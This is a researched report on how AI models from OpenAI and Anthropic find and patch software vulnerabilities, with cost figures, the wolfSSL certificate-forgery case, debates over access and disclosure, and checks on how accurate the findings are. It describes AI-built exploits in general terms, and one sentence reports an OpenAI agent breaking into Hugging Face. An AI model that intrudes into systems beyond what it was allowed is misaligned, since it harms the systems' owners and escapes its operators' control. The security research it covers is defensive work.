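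A working exploit is strong evidence of a flaw's severity because it largely settles whether the protections would have stopped the attack. It is also what an attacker wants. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI found 10 techniques that neither its researchers nor the outside experts they consulted had seen before, and it withheld the details. Producing exploits depends on the less restricted models that OpenAI and Anthropic reserve for vetted users.

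| Result of the Linux run, October 2026 | Number | Total cost divided by this number |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 | $526 |
| Reproduced flaws | 1,724 | $704 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 | $1,038 |
| Distinct privilege-escalation flaws, with patches | 948 | $1,280 |

The whole run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, at the prices OpenAI charges developers to use its models. That is about $1,280 for each of the 948 privilege-escalation flaws the agents reproduced. The true cost per flaw could be higher, because this figure excludes the salaries of the people who reviewed the output, or lower, because the agents also reproduced hundreds of other flaws.

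OpenAI compared the cost with what hacking contests have paid for one exploit of this type, $20,000 at Pwn2Own and $70,000 at TyphoonPWN. It valued the whole set at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, though no contest would pay those prices for all 948 exploits. In a more informative second experiment, OpenAI ran the pipeline on an adapted version of the kernel from Google's kernelCTF reward programme, which has stronger protections and exposes less code. In 112 hours, the pipeline produced 21 root exploits for $32,936 in credits, or roughly $1,570 each. That is only about a fifth more per exploit than on the ordinary kernel, although the pipeline produced far fewer of them.

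Many pipelines have to judge severity without building an exploit every time, and models do this inconsistently. The first severity labels in the Defense Factory were too broad, and changed when staff worded the instructions differently. OpenAI responded by keeping numbered versions of its scoring rules and prompts. It also recorded the priority that human reviewers would have given each finding, and their reasons, so it could test whether a new version did better.

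Repeated checking by different models helps too. A July account on Openwall (2026), a security project that hosts mailing lists, describes a pipeline that assessed a large set of published fixes. Claude Sonnet read 267 of them and dropped 204 as minor. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the remaining 63 against the source code and dropped another 36. The model then tried to refute each finding in the last 27. The analyst concluded that a single pass was unreliable and that the later rounds had caught real errors in the earlier ones. Extra rounds cost little compared with a maintainer's time, but they won't catch errors that all the models miss, and this pipeline used only Claude models.

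### Writing and testing the patch

An agent also wrote a patch for each of the 948 kernel flaws. OpenAI gave the model the relevant source code and told it to run automatic checks on its patch, follow the conventions of the surrounding code, and look for variants of the same mistake. Looking for variants matters because a patch can block the exact input used in the test but leave a slightly different route open.

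A patch must stop the attack without breaking anything else. A patch could easily stop the attack by disabling the feature that contains the flaw, so Defense Factory agents run the patched service and test its normal behaviour as well as the attack. Codex wrote all the patches in that project, and OpenAI later rolled back 0.53% of them.

This is a low rate, but a rollback happens only when somebody notices that a fix has caused trouble. A patch that breaks nothing but only partly fixes the flaw would not be counted. OpenAI also wrote the software it was patching, controls where it runs, and can reverse a bad change quickly. Kernel maintainers have to consider many kinds of machine and users who never contact them. OpenAI was accordingly more cautious about its kernel patches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* quotes the company as saying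 that the patches can be correct and resist variants of the attack "with human expert-guided iteration".

OpenAI nevertheless considers automatic patch writing essential at the present rate of discovery, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. A report with a tested patch gives the maintainer something to correct, which can be quicker than writing a fix from scratch, or slower if the patch is based on a misunderstanding of the code.

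### Review by people

Since September 2025, OpenAI has required a security engineer to review every report that an automated system generates about other people's software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) asks the reviewer to check accuracy, quality and whether others can reproduce the result. In the Linux run, researchers reviewed every exploit, patch and proposed severity rating before anything went to the kernel's maintainers. The agents took 12 hours to search and 30 to reproduce their findings. The scan and the manual analysis together took ten days.

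By the end of those ten days, the main kernel code contained patches for 61 of the 948 flaws. Another 43 had patches in staging, a step short of the main code, and people were publicly reporting and discussing 299 more. If the groups do not overlap, that leaves 545 flaws, more than half, with no visible progress. TechRadar read the 61 fixes as a sign that some of the flaws were not new. OpenAI thanked other researchers who had contributed findings, so some of the fixes probably came from their reports. The 61 fixes are better evidence of how fast kernel developers were working than of how many of OpenAI's patches they had accepted.

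OpenAI has sent hundreds of reports and patches, beginning with the most serious flaws, as the kernel community had suggested. It plans to send the rest through Patch the Planet. Projects that join can ask for help confirming flaws, writing patches or improving how they build and release their software. Engineers reproduce the evidence for each finding themselves and reassess its severity before they report it. They write the patch in the form the maintainers prefer. The maintainers decide which patches to use and how to disclose the flaw.

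By 22 June 2026, Trail of Bits engineers were working full-time on 19 projects and had identified hundreds of security issues and merged dozens of patches. OpenAI wrote that it paid for the human stage because its models also produce "a high volume of false positives". The work sometimes goes beyond individual repairs. In *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits takes most pride in lasting changes at python.org, the website that distributes the Python programming language. Engineers added automatic scanning to its release process and restricted bulk deletions to their intended targets. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, fixed a group of privately reported flaws almost immediately.

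### Deploying the fix and checking it

When OpenAI followed up on repairs to its own systems, it found that some fixes engineers had merged were not running on its machines. It now retests the live service after deployment and treats the repair as unfinished if the test fails or gives an unclear result. Agents post a comment when they confirm that a fix works. They don't yet reopen a case automatically when the flaw is still there, because the fix may not have reached the machines yet, and OpenAI is still working out how to allow for such delays.

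OpenAI can do this last check because it owns the machines. A kernel developer cannot retest strangers' phones and servers, and a library maintainer cannot retest other companies' products that use the library.

### The wolfSSL flaw, from report to fix

wolfSSL is an open-source library that encrypts connections and checks whom a device is talking to. By its maker's count it protects more than 5 billion applications and devices, including routers and industrial equipment. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that received the number CVE-2026-5194 and a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

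The flaw concerned certificates, the files used to prove a website's identity. An organisation that devices already trust signs each certificate. It signs a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, rather than the whole file. A device that receives the certificate calculates the fingerprint again and checks it against the signature. A shorter fingerprint has fewer possible values, so an attacker has a better chance of producing a false certificate that passes this check.

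wolfSSL failed to check that the fingerprint was long enough for the type of key in use, and also lacked a check on the identifier that names the fingerprint's algorithm. The release notes that Solar Designer (2026), in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*, relayed to a security mailing list show that the mistake affected several kinds of signature. A device could therefore accept a certificate with weaker protection than the standards require. Mythos Preview went on to build an exploit that forged certificates. Anthropic explained that an attacker could have used it to host a fake bank website that looked entirely legitimate to the user.

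According to the CVE record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), the flaw affects ECDSA, a widely used signature type, only in copies of the library that also have either of two newer signature types switched on. The attacker also needs the signing organisation's public key, which is usually easy to get because such keys are meant to be public.

Ordinary use would not have revealed the mistake, because genuine certificates passed and nothing crashed. Only a test with a deliberately defective certificate exposes a missing check. A model can detect the missing check by reading the code and then write such a test.

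wolfSSL repaired the flaw quickly. It reserved the CVE number on 30 March 2026, released the corrected version 5.9.1 on 8 April and published the record the next day. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. wolfSSL titled the change as a fix for insufficient enforcement of digest size in generating and verifying signatures, so it covers both creating a signature from a fingerprint that is too short and accepting one. Anthropic first described the forgery publicly on 22 May, 44 days after the release, and did not publish its technical analysis then.

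Many affected devices could not use the new version immediately. Manufacturers build wolfSSL into firmware, the permanent software inside a device, and owners often don't know it is there. Clubic's *wolfSSL corrige une faille de sécurité critique* advised technical teams to check which of their products contain the library, and which version. For many products already in service, the manufacturer has to put the corrected library into an update before the owner can install it.

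## The main views on early access

Anthropic can defend early access by citing the wolfSSL repair, in which the maintainers fixed a serious flaw in widely used code before anyone published an attack. Critics can reply that some devices still need the update. Five overlapping views recur among the people who run, use and criticise the programmes. Stenberg, cURL's lead developer, has argued for parts of three of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved closer to their critics' positions since April.

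### Restrict first, widen later

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it expected many other AI companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If so, holding back one model cannot keep such tools from attackers for long. It only affects who gets them first, and Anthropic wants that to be the people who maintain the most important code.

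The company also thinks that a shortage of skilled attackers used to protect everyone. Many flaws sat in old code for years because few people could find or exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to find and exploit flaws overnight and woke up to a complete working exploit. A model that does this for any customer removes that protection before the code's owners have had time to fix the flaws.

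The argument has four premises:

- Models of similar strength will spread soon, whatever Anthropic does.
- Safeguards cannot yet stop attackers without also getting in the way of many defenders.
- Repairing code that many organisations build on protects all of them, so a small number of members can protect a very large number of people.
- Members can repair a good share of their flaws before the other models arrive.

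Anthropic's own estimates cast doubt on the last premise. At the launch in April, Anthropic wrote that defending the world's software might take years, while AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months. If so, the head start will end long before the work does. Anthropic's answer is that members should fix code and also learn how to run security when cheap and powerful models are common, so that others can copy their methods. It also planned to shift its own help steadily from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

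The third premise has critics too. ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* quoted Daniel Bechenea, a security manager at Pentest-Tools, who said that software makers' progress doesn't help organisations install patches any faster. In May Anthropic reported that patched software was rolling out much more quickly, citing an unusually large set of patches from Palo Alto Networks, a growing number from Microsoft, and faster repairs at Oracle. Most of this concerns what the makers released. The exception is Oracle's cloud, where customers don't have to install anything because Oracle runs it.

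Some of the discomfort with this approach comes from one company deciding whose code matters most. Anthropic seemed aware of this in April, when it suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be better placed to run the work.

### Verify many defenders quickly

OpenAI doubts that the danger begins with one particular model. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, the company argued that attackers were already experimenting with AI and that skilled users kept getting stronger results from existing models by giving them more computing time and better supporting software. It concluded that safeguards could not be put off until "a single future threshold". By the same reasoning, defenders lose time if they must wait for a company to decide that the threshold has been reached.

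OpenAI also objects to picking defenders by hand. It does not think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and prefers objective tests, such as identity checks, that it can automate over time. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) adds that AI's advantages must reach beyond the largest companies to water utilities, community banks and local governments, many of which run old systems with few staff. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's richest companies, which have large security teams, and attackers who find them well defended can target a town's water utility instead.

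For early access to work, the checks must keep out most attackers, the safeguards on ordinary models must be good enough for everybody else, and small organisations must be able to use what they are given.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about safeguards, though they were partly talking about different models. In April OpenAI believed that its existing safeguards reduced the risk enough for broad release of its current models, and it expected them to suffice for stronger models coming soon. It made an exception for models it had trained to be more permissive. In its June announcement, Anthropic took the opposite view about Mythos Preview. By August OpenAI accepted that models with reduced safeguards carried extra risks, both from people misusing them and from models acting against their users' intentions. It had good reason to mention the second risk, since one of its own agents had broken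 into Hugging Face in July. It widened access anyway because it considered wide access for defenders crucial.

OpenAI acknowledges that small organisations may not gain much from access alone. It started a pilot with MS-ISAC, a centre that shares information about threats among American state and local bodies. The pilot is meant to train an initial group of public-sector and water-system staff and help them check findings.

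People outside the large companies have their own complaints about narrow access. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) recounted that he accepted an offer of Mythos Preview for cURL, signed the contract and then waited for weeks until somebody else who had access ran the scan and sent him a report. He didn't much mind, because he had no time to experiment with prompts, but the episode shows that help can be slow to arrive even after access is offered.

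OpenAI's approach draws a similar complaint. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026), a developer who teaches at Université Paris 8, called restricted access a practical response to a model that can write attacks. But O'Shei objected that vetting mostly helps companies that can afford it, and leaves the independent maintainers whose code those companies rely on to receive whatever the discovery tools find. OpenAI would presumably point to Patch the Planet and its subsidised credits, and Anthropic now offers free scans for open-source projects.

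OpenAI and Anthropic never differed as much in practice as their language suggested. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described OpenAI's approach in May as more open but still carefully gated, and Anthropic opened its own scheme to applicants in October. The companies still disagree about which mistake is worse, with OpenAI more worried about refusing a genuine defender and Anthropic about admitting an attacker.

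### Repair is the limit

At least at first, both companies put most of their effort into finding flaws, which is no longer the bottleneck. Stenberg is short of people to judge reports and agree on fixes. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, has counted findings that no maintainer has yet received. Katie Moussouris, founder of the advisory firm Luta Security and co-author of the international standards for handling vulnerability reports, doubts that most organisations can install patches much faster than they do now.

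None of the three says that finding more flaws does harm while repairs lag. In May Stenberg wrote that a project that doesn't use AI analysers gives attackers time to find and use the flaws it has missed. Since then he has complained about the volume of reports. In October Stenberg (2026) announced, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, a release with 22 security fixes, brought forward because one of the flaws was serious. The maintainers had refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg thought this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because it let them review new features again, fill gaps in the documentation and rest. Several other projects also took time off.

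cURL cannot simply refuse reports for good. If the project declines to issue a CVE record for a real flaw, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will issue it. Some of the maintainers also sell support, which obliges them to provide secure releases. Above all, Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, and other posts from the autumn, insisted that pretending a proven flaw doesn't exist because AI found it would betray cURL's users. He praised the quality of Anthropic's free scan in the same post, but found its reports "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Somebody still had to read all of them to find out which ones mattered.

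Garrity (2026) is concerned about the delay before reports reach maintainers. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, he calculated that less than a tenth of Anthropic's candidate findings had reached maintainers nearly five months after the launch. Anthropic attributes the delay to independent human review, the slowest step in its process. Garrity pointed out that other people may find the same flaws in the meantime, and that some maintainers had already fixed theirs before Anthropic wrote to them. Still, he urged readers not to discount AI tools, which he called incredibly valuable for discovering vulnerabilities.

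Moussouris was the least alarmed of the three. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Fronter AI Models Like Mythos and GPT-Cyber Mean for Modern Cybersecurity* quoted her as saying that patching everything on time was never achievable. She wants organisations to install the patches they can and reduce their attack surface, the parts of their systems that outsiders can reach. On her firm's website, she compared the surge to a festival that has spilled into everyone's backyard, and expected teams with mature processes to cope. Her firm sells help with such processes, but the advice seems sound.

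Kara Sprague, chief executive of HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, came closer to saying that discovery itself adds risk. She told the magazine that a backlog of unpatched flaws is a real liability. But most of these flaws were in the code before anyone found them. Finding one makes users less safe if the information leaks, if a public patch shows attackers where to look before users have installed it, or if the report takes maintainers away from something more urgent. All of these happen, but whether they outweigh the benefit depends on how likely attackers are to find the same flaw independently, which AI makes more likely.

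The companies reply that AI can speed up the repairs too. In June OpenAI presented its new tools as going beyond finding flaws, towards automating patches from start to finish. Carlini and colleagues wrote that professional reviewers check every report before it goes out, so that maintainers are not overwhelmed. They also warned that Anthropic might eventually have to relax this requirement, and promised to announce any change beforehand. Relaxing it would clear Anthropic's queue by passing more of the checking to maintainers like Stenberg.

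Hiring outsiders to triage reported flaws may help less than it appears to. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer and open-source maintainer, argued that external researchers cannot contribute much unless the maintainers already trust them. He wrote that, to a maintainer, strangers' reports are about as reliable as a model's raw output. If he is right, the most helpful programmes will be those that keep the same engineers on the same projects for a long time.

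### The claims are unproven

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, thinks journalists accepted Anthropic's account too readily. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and wrote that the common belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models is "just not true". He was also puzzled that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, suspected that something was wrong with the data, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) had already reported in April that some sceptics saw the restriction as marketing.

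The sceptics' case is strongest on the last point. Anthropic trains the model, selects the members, counts the flaws and profits if people believe its model is uniquely powerful, so outsiders should want evidence beyond its own claims.

Schneier's claim about other models is weaker because he offered no test. As one reader commented under his post, someone who complains that the data are secret can't use them to show that a claim is false. Stenberg had better evidence, although from one project. Mythos found a single minor vulnerability in cURL, where other AI tools had already searched the code and prompted many more fixes. He concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing", but noted that the earlier tools had easier flaws to find and that Mythos might do better on other code. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* later reported a release that fixed 18 more flaws,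 found through a community effort after the Mythos scan. Anthropic's own tests of weaker models during the June dispute over Fable 5 also support the sceptics.

Anthropic replies that finding flaws was never its main worry. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that their greatest concern in testing was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. The research group Epoch AI compared the model with others on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and called it a major advance in exploit development. Schneier may therefore be right about finding flaws but wrong if he infers that the restriction was pointless. O'Shei thinks that finding a flaw takes the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it, but the gap between Anthropic's own models on these tests was very large.

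Carlini and colleagues defend the secrecy by saying that it would be irresponsible to describe unfixed flaws in public. As a partial substitute, they published digests, like those in wolfSSL's certificates, of documents that describe the flaws. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so that anyone can confirm that the company had the document in April and has not changed it since. This method can show that particular findings existed, but not what share of the thousands of others are real or how serious they are.

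Some of the criticism doesn't depend on secret data. Garrity compared Anthropic's dashboard with its public lists and found that the totals did not match. Anthropic could clear up the discrepancy without revealing any unfixed flaws.

If the sceptics are right that widely available models find flaws as well as Mythos does, then holding Mythos back gave defenders little extra time, but their software is in no less danger. Stenberg, who dismissed the hype, also wrote that anyone with time and some curiosity can now find security problems. That is a reason to get good tools to defenders quickly, a view closer to OpenAI's position than to Anthropic's original one.

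### Disclosure itself must change

Himanshu Anand, the Cloudflare analyst who turned a React patch into an exploit in half an hour, thinks the 90-day custom no longer has a basis. According to The Decoder, he rejects the assumptions that nobody else has found the flaw, that exploits take time to build, and that the maker has a comfortable head start on the patch.

Anand wants software makers to treat a critical flaw as an emergency from the moment the report arrives. He wants researchers to press for shorter deadlines, and administrators to install patches at once instead of waiting for a monthly maintenance slot.

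Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, thinks that even a hint about a flaw can reveal too much. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him reporting that his own AI agents could work out an exploit before a public patch existed, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. The software developer Simon Willison commented that this seems incompatible with embargoes. In an embargo, the people preparing a fix agree to keep the flaw secret until a set date, but many people have to be told that it exists.

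Embargoes also fail when someone outside them finds the same flaw. In May, Linux distributions had five days to prepare patches for a flaw called Dirty Frag, but third parties who had discovered the same class of flaw published within hours.

Valsorda agrees that confidentiality matters much less than it did, because attackers can ask their own models. But he adds that attackers probably have the same trouble as defenders in telling real flaws from false ones. If they do, secrecy still has some value, because an attacker who sees a confirmed report or a patch learns which of a model's many suggestions is correct, which can save days of sorting.

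The reformers agree that the old customs are failing, but their remedies differ. Since 26 October, cURL has asked people to report low and medium flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess them and check the fix. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them, and sees no way to avoid it. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy's proposals include more private development, continuous releases, and network filters that block attacks until users have the patch. Unlike cURL's public process, private development would hide the fix. The same reader says Madhavapeddy also asked for access to Glasswing, because small teams like his lacked the strongest models.

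Organisations that run software object to Anand's advice to administrators. Brian Blakley, the security chief of Bellini Capital, who previously held the same job at a payments company, explained in Help Net Security's *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance and the limits of patching* (2026) that payments companies often delay patches deliberately because taking payments offline also costs money. Like Moussouris, he would isolate the vulnerable system until it is patched.

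Michael Daniel, president of the Cyber Threat Alliance and a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told AFP in *Tech debt coming due* (2026) that attackers have historically exploited only five or six percent of vulnerabilities, and that he saw no sign of an increase. That is a reason not to treat every flaw as an emergency. But attackers now exploit those few much sooner, so somebody has to pick them out quickly, and there is a shortage of people who can judge reports.

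### A lasting advantage or a permanent race

Anthropic hopes for more than a head start. It wrote of a "durable advantage" for defenders in April and a "permanent" one in June. Carlini and colleagues base this hope on the history of fuzzing. When large-scale fuzzing began, some people feared it would help attackers find more flaws. It did, but defenders gained more in the end. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of language models, though attackers may benefit first if the leading laboratories release models carelessly.

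Models would find the flaws in old code for maintainers to fix, and developers would run the same models on new code before releasing it. An attacker searching that code with an equally good model would then find little worth using. Defenders can win this way because a repair is permanent, while attackers have to keep looking for new flaws.

Daniel holds a more cautious version of this hope. He expects a chaotic period with a great many patches, followed by software that has fewer flaws from the start. He repeats a comparison made by Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, who called the process a cleansing forest fire of old software. Daniel thinks this will change the nature of the cybersecurity problem but not solve it.

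The hope will come true only if models eventually stop finding serious flaws, maintainers remove flaws faster than new code adds them, and owners update or replace their old systems. The last condition looks the hardest to meet. CyberScoop described skilled hacking groups that exploit forgotten firmware and routers whose manufacturers closed long ago. Nobody is left to write patches for those routers, however good the models become.

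Some people expect a permanent race because attackers can move faster than defenders. In April the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, warned in a memo that "attackers gain disproportionate benefit" from the new models because existing patch cycles were not designed for them. Two years ago Blakley believed that AI would help both sides about equally, but he has abandoned that view. He now argues that everyone can find flaws faster, while defenders still have to test each patch, get approval and schedule the interruption to service. On this view, attackers will keep exploiting flaws before the fixes are installed, even as code improves.

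The memo is mostly about the near future, while Carlini and colleagues write about the distant future, so both could be right. The disagreement is about whether the difficult period ends.

OpenAI's position lies between these forecasts. It says defenders have two structural advantages: access to their own code, and newer models than the open-weight ones that attackers use. It recommends continuously finding and fixing flaws instead of doing a single clean-up. This plan can work even if the supply of flaws never runs out, but only if defenders keep paying for the work and the newest models stay ahead of the open-weight ones.

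Stenberg's experience so far fits either forecast. In May he thought that new flaws in cURL were slowly becoming harder to find. In October he saw no end to the reports and expected no decrease for several months. Both can be true, because better models and wider access to them can make up for the growing difficulty.

### Six disputed questions

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions, and no view gains from every answer.

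| Question | Views that depend on a favourable answer | Views that an unfavourable answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Are the reported flaws real and serious? | Both companies' views. If most reports are false or trivial, early access mainly creates work. | "The claims are unproven". "Repair is the limit" holds either way, since somebody has to check false reports too. |
| Can repairs keep up with discoveries? | "Restrict first" most of all, because its members have only a limited time to repair their code. | "Repair is the limit". |
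| Do repairs reach users before attackers use the flaws? | "Restrict first", which counts on fixes protecting everyone downstream. | "Disclosure itself must change", and the forecast of a permanent race. |
| How long do defenders stay ahead of openly available models? | Both companies' views. OpenAI's continuous cycle needs the lead to last. | "The claims are unproven", if other models were already as good. A short lead also favours giving defenders access quickly. |
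| Does the supply of flaws run out? | The hope of a lasting advantage. | The forecast of a permanent race. "Repair is the limit" would then describe a lasting condition. |
| Who gets access, and what do the controls cost? | "Restrict first", if a few large organisations carry most of the risk. "Verify many", if checks stop attackers without shutting out small defenders. | Criticism of both companies, if attackers pass the checks or maintainers do not. |

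## Are the reported flaws real and serious?

By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the flaws that Anthropic's models reported in open-source software and judged 94.2% of them real. cURL's maintainers reviewed five flaws that Mythos Preview had reported in their code and accepted one. These results can both be right because the firms and the maintainers judged different samples and defined a real flaw differently.

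### How the outside firms check a report

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that its models produce, before anyone has checked it. On 2 November there were 37,966 candidates. Anthropic sends some to six security firms, prioritizing those that look high or critical in severity. A firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. The true-positive rate is the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirm.

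Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if somebody had already reported the flaw. It also counts real flaws that the maintainers probably won't fix, either because the project's threat model excludes them or because attackers can't normally reach the code. It does this because a firm gives its verdict before the maintainers see the report, when nobody knows what they will do. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms sometimes make mistakes, and considers the number of patches (629 by that date) a more reliable but slower measure.

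In May, Anthropic reported that reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Anthropic did a small number of these reviews itself. The November figure of 94.2% covers findings of every severity, including some from later models, so the rise from 90.6% doesn't show that the models became more accurate.

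Neither sample was random. By November the firms had reviewed only about 17% of the candidates, and nobody knows whether the other 31,590 are as good. In May, Anthropic assumed that unreviewed findings would be confirmed at the same rate as reviewed ones. It multiplied the 6,202 flaws that the model had rated high or critical by the 62.4% confirmation rate, and estimated that it was on track to have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code.

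The rate also leaves out the 3,225 reports that Anthropic had sent to maintainers unchecked by the firms, often because the maintainers asked for them. According to the dashboard, these may contain false positives.

### Withdrawn and duplicate findings

Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher, doubts the true-positive rate because more findings were withdrawn than fixed after review. In September, Garrity counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives updated counts of 419 withdrawn and 217 fixed, along with more than 1,650 duplicates. Garrity found it odd that the claimed rate had risen in the meantime.

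Garrity misread the ledger's labels, however. According to Anthropic, a withdrawn entry may be a finding that the company retracted, a flaw that was already known, or an entry that it replaced after editing the details, while a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. He took the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic was holding them back, but those would be marked withdrawn. Duplicates also don't lower the true-positive rate, since they describe real bugs.

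Some of the reports wasted maintainers' time. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that by early October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for them. The November total is lower, at 3,225, because Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The drop is about as large as the rise in duplicates, so most of the duplicates were probably among the reports that no firm had checked. That would explain why the firms' confirmation rate stayed high even as the number of duplicates in the ledger grew.

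### How serious the flaws are

Claude's severity ratings are much less reliable than its claims that a flaw exists. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity suspects that the model was using a generic prompt instead of one written by a specialist in severity. He also complained that the ledger omits the detailed metrics behind each rating, which makes the cause of the gap hard to find.

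Maintainers usually publish their rating in a security advisory, so his comparison leaves out flaws without one. His result is still fairly close to Anthropic's own figures. If Claude had also rated as high or critical every flaw that the maintainers did, they agreed with about 56% of Claude's serious ratings, while the reviewers in May agreed with 62.4%. When a count of "high or critical" flaws rests only on the model's rating, reviewers would therefore probably confirm somewhat more than half.

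Part of the disagreement is about context. A model can see from the code what a mistake makes possible, but the maintainers know more about how people run the software. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026), Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, similarly says that a valid flaw in an exposed critical system is very different from one behind effective isolation.

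Some of the findings are serious. The published records include a complete login bypass in the workplace chat program Rocket.Chat, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and a flaw in the publishing platform Ghost that let strangers read its database. Attackers have since exploited the Ghost flaw, according to VulnCheck. The records also include several low-severity memory errors in Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic.

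### Five findings in cURL

The cURL scan is the clearest example of how much the answer depends on who judges the flaws. The report that Stenberg (2026) received on 6 May covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". The word "confirmed" amused him because the model had confirmed the flaws itself by rereading the source code. No outside firm appears to have checked them.

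The cURL security team spent several hours on the five reported vulnerabilities. Three were false positives, because they described shortcomings that cURL's documentation already covers. The fourth was an ordinary bug, and the fifth was a real vulnerability of low severity. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and Stenberg thought these were well explained, with hardly any false positives.

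The five findings might have scored much better under Anthropic's definition. A firm could have reproduced the three documented shortcomings and classed them as real but outside the project's threat model, which would have made them true positives. The cURL team asks whether it should treat the behaviour as a security problem in cURL, and it decided that it should not for those three.

A larger set of cURL reports supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends maintainers findings that no firm has reviewed. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published in November, lists the verdicts on 45 of them: 5 low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 3 reports of things that were not bugs, and 1 report that was wrong. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real mistake in the code, which is close to the rate that Anthropic's firms report. But only 11% described a vulnerability, and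 none was serious.

| Result | Sample | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| 90.6% real, 62.4% high or critical (May) | 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical | Outside firms, and Anthropic in a few cases |
| 94.2% real (2 November) | 6,376 findings of any severity | Outside firms |
| 51.3% high or critical, against Claude's 91.5% (8 September) | Findings with both ratings | Maintainers |
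| 1 of 5 a vulnerability (May) | One Mythos Preview scan of cURL | cURL's security team |
| 5 of 45 vulnerabilities, 36 more real bugs (November) | OSS Scanner reports on cURL | cURL's security team |

cURL is an unusual project, which people and machines have checked more often than almost any other. Before Mythos Preview arrived, three other AI tools (AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security) had led to between 200 and 300 fixes there in eight to ten months. A model that searches such code will find fewer serious flaws, and so a larger part of what it reports will be trivial. The share of real vulnerabilities is probably higher in projects that nobody has searched so thoroughly.

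A short list of findings also doesn't mean that few flaws remain. The later community effort found 18 flaws, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity, according to SecurityWeek. One had been in the code for 25 years, so it was there when Mythos Preview scanned it.

### The survey of Glasswing partners

In October Anthropic published a much larger count. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code had found about 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 were rated high or critical. Todd attributes these to the partners alone, whereas Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) counts them in the combined total. Either way, they make up about a quarter of the flaws.

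The partners' figures came from a survey that only 33 organisations answered, Punto Informatico reported, and fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Anthropic expects the true number of flaws to be at least five times higher. Glasswing had about 200 members by June, roughly six times as many as answered, so Anthropic presumably scaled up the survey total. This assumes that members that didn't answer found about as many flaws as those that did. But organisations with impressive results may have been more likely to reply, and about three-quarters of the members joined only in June. A few very large software makers could also have found most of the reported flaws, which averaged nearly 4,000 per respondent.

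Each partner judged the flaws in its own code, presumably by its own standard of what "verified" means. The partners have an advantage over the reviewing firms, because they know the software and have to deal with the consequences. But outsiders cannot check their judgments. The survey is good evidence that large companies found many flaws they considered real, but weak evidence for any exact number.

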